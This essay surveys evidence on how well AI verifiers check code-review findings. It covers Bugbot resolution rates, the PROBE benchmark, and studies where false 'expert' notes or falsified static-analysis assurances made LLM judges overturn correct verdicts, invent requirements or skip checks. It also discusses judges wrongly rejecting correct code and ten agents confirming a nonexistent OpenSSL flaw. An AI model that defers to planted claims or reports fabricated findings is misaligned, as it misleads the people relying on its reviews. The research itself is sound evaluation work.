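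paddo's own figures are harder to interpret. Over five weeks, models from other companies carried out 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 45 of these reviews contained at least one bug that "held up". About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong. In both cases it was Claude that checked the findings, so the quarter is really Claude's rejection rate. Some may have been true findings that Claude failed to recognise, and some of those that held up may have been false. Many of the reviews also went over the same code, since the 29 that found serious bugs concerned only about ten changes. paddo calls the numbers "a signal, not a benchmark".

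A true finding can also be irrelevant to the change under review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights a reviewer from the October account that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Anthropic's service marks such bugs with a separate grey label. They may be real, but the pull request's author did not cause them and may reasonably leave them alone.

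### Bugbot's resolution rate

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also sells a code reviewer called Bugbot. The version launched in July 2025 made eight passes over each change, combined the results by majority vote, and then ran them through a validator model to catch false positives. Before merging their pull requests, developers resolved 52% of the bugs this version reported. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao treats the unresolved reports as false positives and says the resolution rate has since reached 78%.

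The newer figure comes from 50,310 pull requests in public repositories. For each comment, a language model judged whether the developers had addressed it before the merge. Zhao applied the same method to five competing tools, whose rates ranged from 31% to 63%. The tools run on different projects, so the differences in rates may partly reflect how willing each project's developers are to act on comments.

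Whether a developer resolves a finding doesn't establish whether it is true. The developer may leave a true finding for a later pull request or decide that the bug is too rare to matter, and a resolved finding may be false. The AI company Imbue (2026) ran a reviewer on 15 programming tasks whose code already passed all the tests. The reviewer raised issues in eight. In six it asked for more tests, and in the other two it pointed to real issues or possible edge cases. Coding agents then acted on the comments, and most of the results were no better or worse than before. A judge that checks whether somebody addressed a comment could count all eight as successes, although six reported no defect.

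This matters more as coding agents take over the repairs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes an agent that changes code in response to review comments, including those from Anthropic's own reviewer. If such an agent resolves nearly every comment, the resolution rate measures its tendency to act on comments, whether or not they are correct. Suppose developers fix 90% of true findings and 10% of false ones. A resolution rate of 52% then implies a precision of about 53%. If agents later raise the share of false findings that get "fixed" to 60%, a resolution rate of 78% implies a precision of only 60%. Most of the increase in the resolution rate would come from agents acting on false findings. The assumed shares of true and false findings fixed are invented, and Zhao does not report how many of the resolutions came from agents.

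The rise from 52% to 78% also doesn't show how much the vote or the validator contributes, because Cursor changed Bugbot many times in between. It tried each change in an offline experiment and shipped it if the resolution rate improved. This is a sensible way to make a tool that developers act on, but it selects changes for their effect on the figure that Cursor publishes. A change could pass either by making more findings true or by making them easier to comply with.

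Cursor now also turns developers' reactions into rules for later reviews. It treats a downvote as a sign that a finding was not useful. A reply may explain what was wrong with the finding, and a human reviewer's comment may identify a bug that Bugbot missed. The replies and comments are especially valuable because a count of resolved findings leaves out both these explanations and the missed bugs.

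### Bugs that maintainers fix

If neither silence nor a repair proves that a finding is true, an alternative is to compare findings with bugs that maintainers fixed without prompting from the tool. *PROBE*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the company LogicStar and ETH Zurich, does this for 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. The researchers used language models to search the following 18 months of changes and extract 2,457 reference bugs, all present at the start and later fixed by maintainers.

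Ten models then searched the old versions. A single session on a whole project produced only a handful of findings, so the researchers divided the projects into 740 groups of files and ran a separate session on each. Another model compared the findings with the reference bugs and counted a match if fixing one would also fix the other. In a test with 67 expert-confirmed matches, it found nearly all of them and reported almost no others.

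No model found more than 20.8% of the reference bugs, and at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a reference bug. If 8.1% were read as precision in the usual sense, it would mean that more than nine out of ten findings were false.

Leaving out inconclusive cases, a panel of models confirmed 96% of the findings that matched a reference bug and 84% of those that did not. The panel received 100 findings from each of nine other models and had to try to trigger each bug on realistic input. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged first. If they disagreed, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra took over, and if those two also disagreed, the result was inconclusive.

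Part of the gap exists because maintainers had only 18 months to fix anything. The researchers used the rate of fixes to estimate how many of the old bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years. Even a tool that found exactly those bugs would have scored only 26% to 47% against the 18-month list. For the real tools, they estimated that maintainers would fix 21% to 27% of the findings within ten years. If the pace of repair stays the same, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would still be there.

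These estimates depend on extending a curve far beyond the data. But the types of bugs differ as well, which a shortage of time would not explain:

| | Share of agents' findings | Share of maintainers' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| No code for a kind of input that the program should accept | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Needs a particular environment to appear | 4.7% | 10.8% |
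| Visible only by looking at the output | 0.7% | 3.8% |

The agents mainly read code, which is a good way to find a wrong comparison. Maintainers also hear from users who notice that a chart looks wrong or a file won't open.

The agents' findings resembled each other much more than they resembled the maintainers' fixes. Within the same type of bug, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as with the reference bugs. The agreement extended to other models, which found a reference bug 87% of the time when all nine of a set of Luna runs found it and 5% of the time when none did.

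When several models report the same bug, part of the reason may be that models tend to notice that kind of bug. Their agreement is only weak evidence that a maintainer would want to fix it. About 7% of Luna's findings matched a maintainer's fix, and the share rose only to 10.5% among findings that all ten runs reported.

### How far to trust the panel

The panel judged 84% of the unmatched findings to be valid, but all four of its members were also among the ten models that the researchers tested as bug finders. One researcher therefore graded 180 of the findings without knowing which model had written them or what the panel had decided. The researcher and the panel both reached a clear verdict on 131 findings, and they agreed on 93% of these.

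When most findings are valid, two judges will often agree by luck. *Kappa* corrects for this. It is 0 if the judges agree only as often as chance would predict from their own acceptance rates, and 1 if they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

Here kappa was 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 70% of the findings. The panel's verdicts clearly contained real information about the bugs. The panel also rejected some findings, confirming 89% to 95% of those from some models but only 64% to 73% from others. The lower group included Gemini 3.5 Flash, a member of the panel.

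The published 93% agreement excludes 49 of the 180 findings, more than a quarter, because the researcher or the panel was unsure about them. These are probably the harder cases, so a verifier that must answer "keep" or "drop" for every finding would do worse on them than the 93% suggests.

Another check in the same study went much less well. An agent based on GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed all 2,457 reference bugs and rejected 209. A human then judged a sample of 100 without seeing the agent's verdicts. The agent had rejected 17 of these and the human rejected 12, but both rejected only six of the same bugs. The researchers report a kappa of 0.29 (the counts above give about 0.32). They kept all the reference bugs because they did not trust the agent's corrections.

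If the human was right, the agent kept 77 of the 88 correct entries and 6 of the 12 wrong ones. As a verifier, it would have an *s* of about 0.88 and an *f* of 0.5. These rates are very rough, because the sample had only 12 wrong entries and wasn't representative of the whole list. But this kind of agent evidently can't clean up a reference list by itself.

Differences between the two tasks may explain the gap. At least two models checked each finding. They had to try to reproduce the bug and could leave the result undecided. The audit used a single agent, which had to determine from a project's history whether the bug already existed in January 2025. A mistake about the date could make an entry wrong even if the bug was real. It would therefore be unwise to treat the kappa of 0.77 as a general measure of how well models judge bugs.

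The 12 rejected entries also show that a list models compiled from maintainers' fixes is not perfect ground truth. If the sample were representative, roughly one entry in eight would be wrong in some respect.

### True, worth fixing, and confirmed by another model

People use "true" in three senses when they report results from verifiers. A finding is true in the strict sense if the code behaves as the finding claims and that behaviour is a defect. It is worth fixing if the people responsible for the code would choose to spend time on it. It is confirmed by another model if a verifier or a panel accepted it. A finding can be true in one or two of these senses but not the others.

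Whether a verifier looks useful can depend on the choice of label. In *PROBE*, typically about 70 of every 1,000 findings match a bug that maintainers fixed. A filter that decided exactly as the panel did would keep 67 of those 70 and about 781 of the other 930. It would remove roughly 150 findings, most of them false alarms if the panel is mostly right. Yet the share that matches a maintainer's fix would rise only from 7.0% to 7.9%. Measured against the maintainers' list, the filter would have an *s* of 0.96 and an *f* of 0.84, hardly better than agreeing with every finding.

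Most of the supposedly false findings the verifier keeps are real bugs that nobody fixed. Removing them takes a judgement about priorities, which depends on facts such as how many users the bug affects or whether the project still supports that kind of input. A verifier can't get these facts from the faulty function alone. Cloudflare's second model looks for some of this context in internal documentation, configuration files and records of earlier work to decide whether an attacker could reach the bug in the running service.

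Limiting the number of findings may also help. When GPT-5.6 Luna searched each project in a single session with a basic prompt, it reported only 65 findings across all 20 projects, but 32% of them matched a maintainer's fix. The thorough search produced 2,774 findings, 7% of which matched. That is roughly 190 matching findings, compared with 21 from the basic search, but a team that can only deal with a few findings a week might still prefer the shorter list.

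It is a mistake to use one model's confirmation as the ground truth for a verifier. If both models accept the same false finding, the verifier is marked correct, so its score rises the more closely its decisions match the other model's. In *PROBE*, a person also grades some of the findings, which makes the panel's 84% credible.

The companies could do the same at a modest cost. The panel's verdicts cost 86 cents per finding, and one person graded the 180 findings. If Cloudflare had people grade 180 randomly chosen findings that the validator accepted, and they judged 85% to be true, the 95% margin of error would be about five percentage points. To estimate *s* and *f*, they would also have to grade a sample of those it rejected. Ideally, they would record separately whether each finding is true and whether the team would fix it, since a thumbs-down could mean either that the finding is false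 or that the team wouldn't fix it.

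## When the verifier defers to the reports it is checking

A verifier reads that the code is faulty before it opens the code. Finding 7 in the web-shop example is that the loop has used up the rows. A verifier that has just read this sees the loop and the second use of `rows` as confirmation. A reader who started with the code would first have to find out what `db.query` returns.

*Deference* means adopting a reported verdict because somebody reported it, either against the evidence in the code or without looking for any. A report can bias the verifier's search, so that it collects lines that fit the claim and stops when it has enough. Or the verifier can search properly, find the line that refutes the claim, and still give more weight to the report. Reading more code might help when the search is biased, but not when the verifier has already found the refuting line.

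To measure deference, researchers have to give a model the same case with and without someone else's verdict and compare its answers. Agreement alone doesn't show deference, because a verifier should agree with true findings.

### One false note from an expert

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge other agents' work. Each judge received the full record of an agent's attempt at a task, along with tools for inspecting the result, such as running code or querying a database. Three of the five datasets came from AJ-Bench and involved arranging files, changing databases and researching questions on the web. The other two were Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of repairs to real software. The ground truth came from automatic checks of whether the agent had succeeded.

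Four models each judged about 980 attempts. They first judged every attempt three times without any outside opinion, and the majority verdict counted. They then judged it three more times with a note in their instructions that contradicted this verdict without giving reasons. If the model had passed the attempt, the note said that a domain expert had reviewed it and "determined with confidence" that some requirements were unmet, and if the model had failed it, the note claimed success instead.

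The *harmful flip rate* is the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when the judge saw the note.

| Judge | Correct without the note | Wrong with the note | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 (38%) | 36% to 48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 (28%) | 6% to 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 (24%) | 12% to 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 (11%) | 3% to 27% |

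The paper summarizes this by saying that up to 40% of correct verdicts were overturned. Some verdicts would probably have changed in a second set of runs even without a note, so the smallest rates are hard to interpret. The 77% rate is based on only 47 verdicts.

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note, at 76%. If every note had supported the wrong verdict, its accuracy would have fallen to 47%, the lowest of the four. A team that picks its verifier by accuracy on clean test cases could therefore pick the one that defers most. Sonnet's rate was low, but it may have favoured its own work, because it had also produced the attempts in Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench. On the three AJ-Bench datasets, its rate was 21%, compared with 40% for Opus.

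Even a weak note had some effect. When its imaginary writer admitted they had "only skimmed this quickly", the rate averaged 11% across judges and datasets, compared with 31% for the expert's note.

### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three kinds:

- **Over-trust:** the judge investigates about as well as before and reaches the correct conclusion, but then reverses it. In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, then wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and failed the attempt.
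- **Hallucination:** the judge invents a fact or a requirement to justify the new verdict. After confirming that an agent had sorted nine files correctly by size, one judge decided that the agent had worked in a backup folder that the real check would ignore. There was no such problem.
- **Under-investigation:** the judge skips a check that it made when it had no note. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 people and analysed that. Without a note, the judge counted the real rows and rated the work 25% complete. With a note claiming success, it stopped after 11 tool calls instead of 30 and gave a rating of 95%.

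A panel of three models attributed 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's to over-trust. It attributed 11% of these two judges' harmful flips to under-investigation, compared with 23% across all four judges. The other two judges' harmful flips were spread more evenly across the three kinds of failure.

Three people also labelled 97 of the flips without seeing the panel's answers. Their majority labels were 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The panel found hallucination in 26 of these cases, but the people found it in only nine, so the panel's figures for hallucination are probably too high.

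A verifier can also over-trust a report without saying "I defer". An agent listing instruments in the Metropolitan Museum called one a huqin, the name of a family of Chinese fiddles, while the museum calls it an erhu, a member of that family. The judge treated this as a minor inaccuracy when it had no note, but failed the answer when it had one, even though it found the same facts both times. A verifier of code could similarly find a guard and then dismiss it as "fragile" because the reviewer reported a crash so confidently.

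Requiring a file and line for every claim should help against hallucination and some under-investigation. It helps less with over-trust, because in those cases the judge has already found the right line. The two Claude judges flipped slightly more often in runs with more steps (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23). Unclear cases may take longer and be easier to overturn, so this doesn't prove that investigating causes deference. But the correlations give no reason to expect that telling such a verifier to look harder will solve the problem.

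### Wording, source and direction

In another test, Sonnet marked which of seven or nine kinds of error each failed attempt contained. The notes claimed that every kind was present. The researchers measured the share of the remaining kinds that Sonnet added. For example, if it had marked two out of twelve and then marked eight, the effect would be six out of ten, or 60%.

| What the researchers varied | Effect of the note |
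|---|---|
| Asserts that the errors are present | 46% to 65% |
| Asks the judge to check for them | 22% to 24% |
| Assertion from a domain expert | 80% |
| Assertion from a reviewer | 69% |
| Assertion without a source | 62% |
| Assertion from an automated checker | 54% |
| Assertion from an earlier language-model judge | 38% |
| "Definitely" | 62% |
| "Likely" | 41% |
| "Possibly" | 22% |

The attempts really had failed, so some of the added marks may have been correct. Still, no version of the note contained new evidence. Asking for a check had less than half the effect of an assertion. This suggests a simple precaution for code review, which is to pass on "check whether `c` can be null on line 12" instead of "`c` is definitely null on line 12".

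In four datasets, notes claiming failure overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than notes claiming success: 61% versus 34% for databases, 50% versus 18% for files, 53% versus 14% for web research, and 28% versus 5% for the command line. The order was reversed in SWE-bench, with 21% for failure and 36% for success.

A defect report is a claim of failure, so the first four datasets suggest that a verifier is easily persuaded to keep a false finding. The judges were harder to persuade of a failure on SWE-bench, which is the closest of the five datasets to code review. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because the records contained tests that the agent's repair had passed, which are hard to argue away. The judges may also have seen this widely used benchmark in training.

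### What a warning achieves

Sometimes the note led the judge to correct a wrong verdict, which the researchers call a *helpful flip*. About a third of these flips happened because the judge investigated more thoroughly. One judge could not open a web page with a film director's list of favourites and assumed that the agent had reported it correctly. After reading a note saying that the agent had failed, the judge found an archived copy and saw that one of the films the agent had reported was not on the list.

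One of the four remedies tried on Sonnet was a guard, a single line warning the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and telling it to reach its own conclusion.

| Remedy | Harmful flips, before and after | Helpful flips, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One-line guard | 18% → 5% | 30% → 12% |
| A list of requirements, each with cited evidence | 18% → 16% | 30% → 19% |
| Written advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 18% → 8% | 30% → 13% |
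| A second pass that overturns unsupported "failed" verdicts | 18% → 16% | 30% → 29% |

The guard removed more than half of the helpful flips, but that doesn't make it a bad bargain. Suppose reviewers report 40 true and 60 false findings, and that a verifier judging only the code would keep 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Every report claims a defect, so deference can only turn "drop" into "keep". Sonnet's flip rates would then have these effects:

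| | True findings kept | False findings kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deference | 32 | 12 | 73% |
| Deference without the guard | 34.4 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Deference with the guard | 33.0 | 14.4 | 70% |

The guard removes about 6.2 false findings and 1.4 true ones, so it is worth using unless a missed defect is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers wrote the guard knowing what kind of note it had to defend against, so it may work less well against other kinds of influence.

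These rates don't carry over directly to code review. The note behind every harmful flip was false and came with no argument, whereas a reviewer's report includes evidence such as a line number, a path through the code and an input that supposedly triggers the defect. The verifier can test those details, and one wrong detail can expose a false report, but the details can also make a false report more persuasive.

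### Alarms and assurances in C code

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models claims that they could check against the code. They used PrimeVul, a dataset that pairs vulnerable C and C++ functions with their repaired versions. They wrote a static analysis program that listed the risky operations in each function and noted which checks protected them and which were missing. A language model read the function with these notes and decided whether it was vulnerable. The study covered 916 pairs, eleven model configurations from four vendors, and 16,572 audits.

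Liu and Gao then falsified some of the notes. A *false assurance* was a note that a vulnerable function already contained the missing check. For example, line 12 supposedly made sure a number was not negative, but it contained only `return -1;`. A *false alarm* was a note that a repaired function lacked a check it did contain. The model could refute either kind by reading the function. They compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations, so that only the truth of the notes differed.

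DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of 83 vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. With false alarms, the share of 67 repaired functions that it correctly cleared rose from 67% to 79%, the opposite of the intended effect. The alarms led the model to the flagged operation, where it found the safety check. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, according to a word-matching count that misses some cases.

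In four of seven further models, false assurances lowered the vulnerability detection rate by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. But a false alarm can barely change the verdicts of a model that already calls nearly everything vulnerable, so Liu and Gao also measured how far each false note shifted verdicts towards its claim, an analysis they had specified before running the models. Across the seven models, the shift was 16 points larger for assurances than for alarms (95% interval 10 to 24). One model, Kimi K2.6, barely reacted to either kind of note.

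This seems to conflict with Brown and colleagues' result that claims of failure usually did more damage, although it fits their result on SWE-bench. The difference may be due to how specific the claims were. A judge can refute "nothing checks this index" by finding the check, but to refute "some requirements are unmet" it has to check every requirement. If so, restating a vague warning as an exact claim would make a verifier less likely to defer to it, though neither study tested this.

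The finding a verifier checks is an alarm, but the verifier may also see assurances that there is no problem, such as a comment in the code or an earlier agent's reasons for dismissing a similar finding. One real example is the note in lcms2 that an overflow was "harmless". Trusting the alarm too much leads the verifier to keep false findings, while trusting an assurance leads it to discard true ones.

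Liu and Gao also had the DeepSeek model check each note in a separate call, which is closer to what a verifier does. Here are the results for claims that something was missing:

| Claim | Refuted | Confirmed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 45% | 31% | 24% |
| False | 79% | 6% | 15% |

A verifier that dropped every refuted claim would have a true-keep rate *s* of 0.55 and a false-keep rate *f* of 0.21. If it kept only confirmed claims, *s* would be 0.31 and *f* 0.06. In this test, the model tended to reject alarms rather than defer to them, and it rejected nearly half of the true ones. The test covered only one model, and the claims concerned missing guarantees within a single function, not complete defect reports.

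The model refuted 76% of the false assurances in the same test, so it could usually recognise them when asked to check, but it often didn't check them during the audits.

Changing the instructions did not reliably help. When the notes presented each assurance as something "to verify", detection under false assurances rose from 64% to 82% on the original functions but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, and the smaller increase could have been chance. Printing the cited source line next to the note did not help, even when the line plainly contradicted the note.

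The most successful method checked every note in a separate call, then showed the auditing model which notes the code contradicted. In a test on new functions with hypotheses fixed in advance, detection rose from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, and did not fall when the notes were true. For a second model, Qwen-Plus, detection under false assurances rose from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not statistically significant. In earlier trials, showing the refuted notes had worked better than silently removing them.

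Models also differ in how they react to a bare verdict about code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested eight models on functions labelled with a supposed earlier verdict, such as "vulnerable" or "safe". Six moved towards the earlier verdict, and the GPT model moved away from it. Mistral moved towards weakly worded verdicts and away from strongly worded ones. A team therefore can't assume that two models will defer in the same way.

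### Judges that accept, condemn or answer "no"

A verifier may also lean one way regardless of how the report is worded. The evidence on which way is mixed.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Experts had labelled the comments as valid or invalid. Most of the 14 models recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but typically less than 25% of the invalid ones. A verifier with these rates would keep about 96% of true findings (*s* ≈ 0.96) and at least 75% of false ones (*f* ≥ 0.75). Given 40 true and 60 false findings, it would raise precision only from 40% to about 46%.

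Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so the judges could miss many of them and still have high overall accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. A majority vote of the 14 models caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, while keeping 95.5% of the valid ones. The models are now old, but the task is unusually close to checking review findings.

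*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) found a similar *agreement bias* in models that checked agents using websites, computers and robots. Some of these models detected only half of the failures, and asking for a simple success-or-failure verdict made the bias worse. But not all verifiers tend to accept what they check. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, describes one language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematical answers and another verifier that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

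*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found the opposite tendency, which it calls *over-correction*. On one set of basic exercises, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of the correct programs and accepted only 6.6% of the faulty ones. When the five models tested wrongly rejected code, they claimed a logic error in nearly half of their explanations and relied on a requirement they had made up in another 14%.

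Both of these results describe behavior that would lead a verifier of defect reports to keep false findings, even though they look contradictory. Jain's judges accepted claims that something was wrong with a program, and the over-correcting models found something wrong with programs without being given such a claim.

The over-correction result has another possible explanation. The models had to say whether the code met the requirement, so "no" meant the code failed. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on legal texts and found that, in English, they tended to answer "no" regardless of what "no" meant. Changing a neutral choice such as "valid or void?" into a yes-or-no question increased the answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. When the question was "Do you disagree...?", four of the five models still said "no" more often than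 the neutral version implied, even though "no" now meant the reverse. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. The models were older, and current ones may not share this tendency, but it is easy to test for.

### "Is this a real bug?" and "Can you refute this?"

The two obvious questions for a verifier turn these tendencies into different errors.

| Tendency | "Is this a real bug?" | "Can you refute this?" |
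|---|---|---|
| Accepts what it reads | Says "yes" and keeps too much | Keeps too much if it accepts the finding, but drops too much if it accepts the suggestion that the finding is wrong |
| Condemns correct code | Says "yes" and keeps too much | Says "no" because no guard seems good enough, and keeps too much |
| Answers "no" | Drops too much | Keeps too much |

The last row shows how much can depend on the wording of the question alone. Suppose the verifier would keep 80% of 40 true findings and 20% of 60 false ones, but a quarter of its "yes" answers turn into "no". If it is asked whether each bug is real, it keeps 24 true findings and 9 false ones. Precision stays at 73%, but the verifier loses eight more true findings. If it is asked whether it can refute each finding, it keeps 34 true findings and 24 false ones, and precision falls to 59%.

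The few direct tests of such questions are small or come from other fields. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries (2026)* describes a tool that looks for wrong results in machine-learning software. The model answered the tool's "Real Bug?" question correctly in only four of ten sampled cases. The researchers then had the model challenge its first answer from the opposing side, and they reported a precision of about 71%. Because precision differs from accuracy and ten cases are too few, these figures don't establish how much the second step helped.

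Asking a verifier to refute findings can make it reject correct ones. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), prompts tuned to find errors led models to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. A verifier that rejected correct findings at that rate would have an *s* of about 0.63. Asking for a refutation also doesn't guarantee one. In Agarwal's project, more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, wrongly agreed that the OpenSSL vulnerability was real.

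A neutral question avoids some of these problems. For the receipt example, the verifier could choose between "a guest order reaches line 12 with a null pointer" and "something prevents this", and cite the deciding line either way. Its developers could also ask the model both original questions about each finding, in separate calls. If many verdicts differ between the two, the model is responding to the wording as well as the code.

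### How much of the report to show

The verifier needs a statement of the finding, so it has to see some of the report. Even a fresh session contains whatever text the pipeline passes on. But the verifier doesn't need to be told how confident the reviewers were, how many agreed or whether an earlier stage marked the finding "confirmed". These details provide little information about the code, and Brown and colleagues' results suggest they can have a large effect on the verifier.

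The reviewers' reasoning is a harder case. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had models judge answers with and without the reasoning behind them. On one set of general-knowledge questions, 23.2% of the answers were correct, but the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% without the reasoning and even more with it. An argument can be consistent and still rest on a false premise, as in finding 7. The paper's result concerns weak judges, and a stronger one might make better use of the same reasoning.

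Hiding information can also make a model miss real vulnerabilities. When Liu and Gao removed all assurances from the notes, the model's detection rate fell by 10 percentage points in cases where the notes had been true. A reviewer's reasoning may likewise name a distant function that the verifier would otherwise overlook.

A compromise is to show the verifier the report only after it has answered a neutral question about the code. Before reading about a crash, it could answer "Which functions call `send_receipt`, and what do they guarantee about `c`?" It would then have already noted the check on line 34 when it read the claim. Andrade and colleagues had their judges first describe what success should look like, given only the task and the initial screen. This improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points.

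In Liu and Gao's version, the model gave a verdict on the function alone and then reconsidered it with the notes. This was less effective against false notes, improving detection by only about 5 points in the development trials when the notes gave false assurances. But it was the only method that made true notes measurably useful.

None of these experiments used reviewers' findings, so the best order of steps remains uncertain. A reasonable starting point is to turn the report into neutral questions about particular lines, let the verifier record its answers, and only then show it the reviewers' argument. This can reduce deference, but it can't correct mistakes the verifier would make without seeing any report.

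## When the verifier shares the reviewers' blind spots

A verifier can make the same mistake as the reviewers even if it never sees their reports. For example, it may expect `db.query` to return something that can be read only once. If it doesn't open the file that defines `db.query`, it may conclude from the web-shop function alone that the loop uses up the rows, and so confirm finding 7.

A *shared blind spot* is a kind of error that the reviewers and the verifier tend to make on the same cases. A team can distinguish it from deference to the reviewers' report by asking the verifier a neutral question about the code in a session without the report. If the verifier still answers wrongly, it probably has the same blind spot, but if the wrong answer disappears, the report caused it.

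If the verifier shares the reviewers' blind spots, it may confirm a false finding, such as finding 7. All the models may also miss a real defect, such as a spreadsheet running the customer's note as a formula. A person who checks the final list can discover the false finding, but the missed defect won't be on the list.

Agreement between reviewers can make it look as if they have missed nothing. Suppose code has 50 defects and two reviewers find 40 each. If they missed defects independently, they would have about 32 in common and find 48 between them. But if they tend to miss the same defects, they might have 36 in common and find only 44. A standard way to estimate the total, borrowed from counting wild animals, is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap. This gives 40 × 40 / 36, or about 44, which is the number they found, so the review looks complete. The estimate is too low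 because it assumes the reviewers miss defects independently, and six defects are still in the code.

### Why random false findings make a poor test

Suppose a reviewer could make 1,050 false claims about a program. The code plainly refutes 1,000 of them, and the reviewer has a 3% chance of reporting each one. The other 50 seem right to most models, and the reviewer has a 60% chance of reporting each one. On average, the reviewer reports 30 false findings of each kind, so the claims that seem right are about 5% of the possible false claims but half of the false findings that reach the verifier.

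The verifier will probably accept many of the same false claims as the reviewers. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true findings, 10% of the ordinary false ones and 80% of the false ones that come from shared blind spots. A researcher who tested it on a random sample of the 1,050 claims would measure a false-keep rate *f* of about 0.13, and would predict a precision of 82% for a list with 40 true and 60 false findings. But *f* is 0.45 on the false findings that the reviewer actually reports, so the actual precision is 57%.

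The table shows what happens if a second verifier with the same rates checks the findings that the first one kept.

| | True | Ordinary false | Shared false | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| Kept after one pass | 36 | 3 | 24 | 57% |
| Kept after two passes | 32.4 | 0.3 | 19.2 | 62% |

The first pass removes most of the ordinary false findings. Of the 27 false findings that remain, 24 are shared, so the second pass has an *f* of 0.72. Predicting the precision after the second pass from the overall rates (*s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.45), as if the two passes were independent, gives 73%, which is too high.

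More passes mainly lose true findings. For the shared kind, *s*/*f* is only 0.9/0.8, so each pass improves the odds by an eighth. Reaching 73% precision would take six passes, which would drop about 19 of the 40 true findings. Even this assumes that each pass judges each shared finding afresh. If the second verifier always repeats the first one's verdicts, precision stays at 57%.

Agarwal points out that language models used as both reviewers and verifiers share the biases of their training data. This is another reason why the low *f* that Xiong and Zhang measured on CodeQL alerts may be too optimistic for a model's findings. A better test would use findings from the team's own reviewers that people have established are false.

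### A flaw that OpenSSL did not have

The clearest published example comes from Agarwal's first campaign on OpenSSL, the encryption library. More than 80 agents took part. Ten dedicated reviewers, including a stronger model that acted as arbiter, all confirmed a vulnerability that did not exist. They rated its severity 5.9 out of 10.

The supposed flaw concerned encrypted messages. The sender encrypts the message with a random key, adds *padding* (extra bytes in a prescribed pattern) to that key, then encrypts the padded key for the recipient. If a program's behaviour shows whether the padding in an altered message is valid, attackers can send many altered versions and gradually work out the secret from the responses. Cryptographers call such a program a *padding oracle*.

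All the agents assumed that valid padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key. On that assumption, an attacker could tell whether an altered message had valid padding by checking whether it decrypted properly.

The assumption is true for the original message but not for the attacker's altered versions. When the attacker changes the encrypted key, decryption produces different bytes. These may happen to have valid padding, but the key inside is still wrong, so a later check on the message's integrity fails. From outside, this looks the same as a failure caused by invalid padding, so the attacker learns nothing.

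Another agent, working in a fresh context, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with a wrong key returned identical values, which refuted the finding. More reviewers who started from the same assumption could have kept confirming it.

Agarwal sometimes says that all of the 80-odd agents endorsed the false finding, but only the ten dedicated reviewers appear in the detailed account, though ten is still a lot. The reason they agreed is less certain. Agarwal blames assumptions that the models acquired in training, but also mentions a habit carried over from other work. Agents that check a technical standard have only its text to reason from, and Agarwal's agents reasoned the same way about OpenSSL, although they could have run the code. The published account also doesn't rule out that some of the ten deferred to earlier verdicts.

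A smaller case from Agarwal's work on another encryption library, wolfSSL, involved erasing private keys from memory. Three agents read the same passage of a specification and all got the byte order wrong. Byte order determines which end of a stored value comes first, so the bytes 1 and 2 can stand for 258 or 513. A stronger agent that started without the earlier discussion noticed the mistake. The stronger model or the fresh start could explain why it succeeded.

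### Programs written separately that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, some proposed making critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately. The versions would run side by side, and the system would use the majority's answer. The proposal relied on separate teams making different mistakes.

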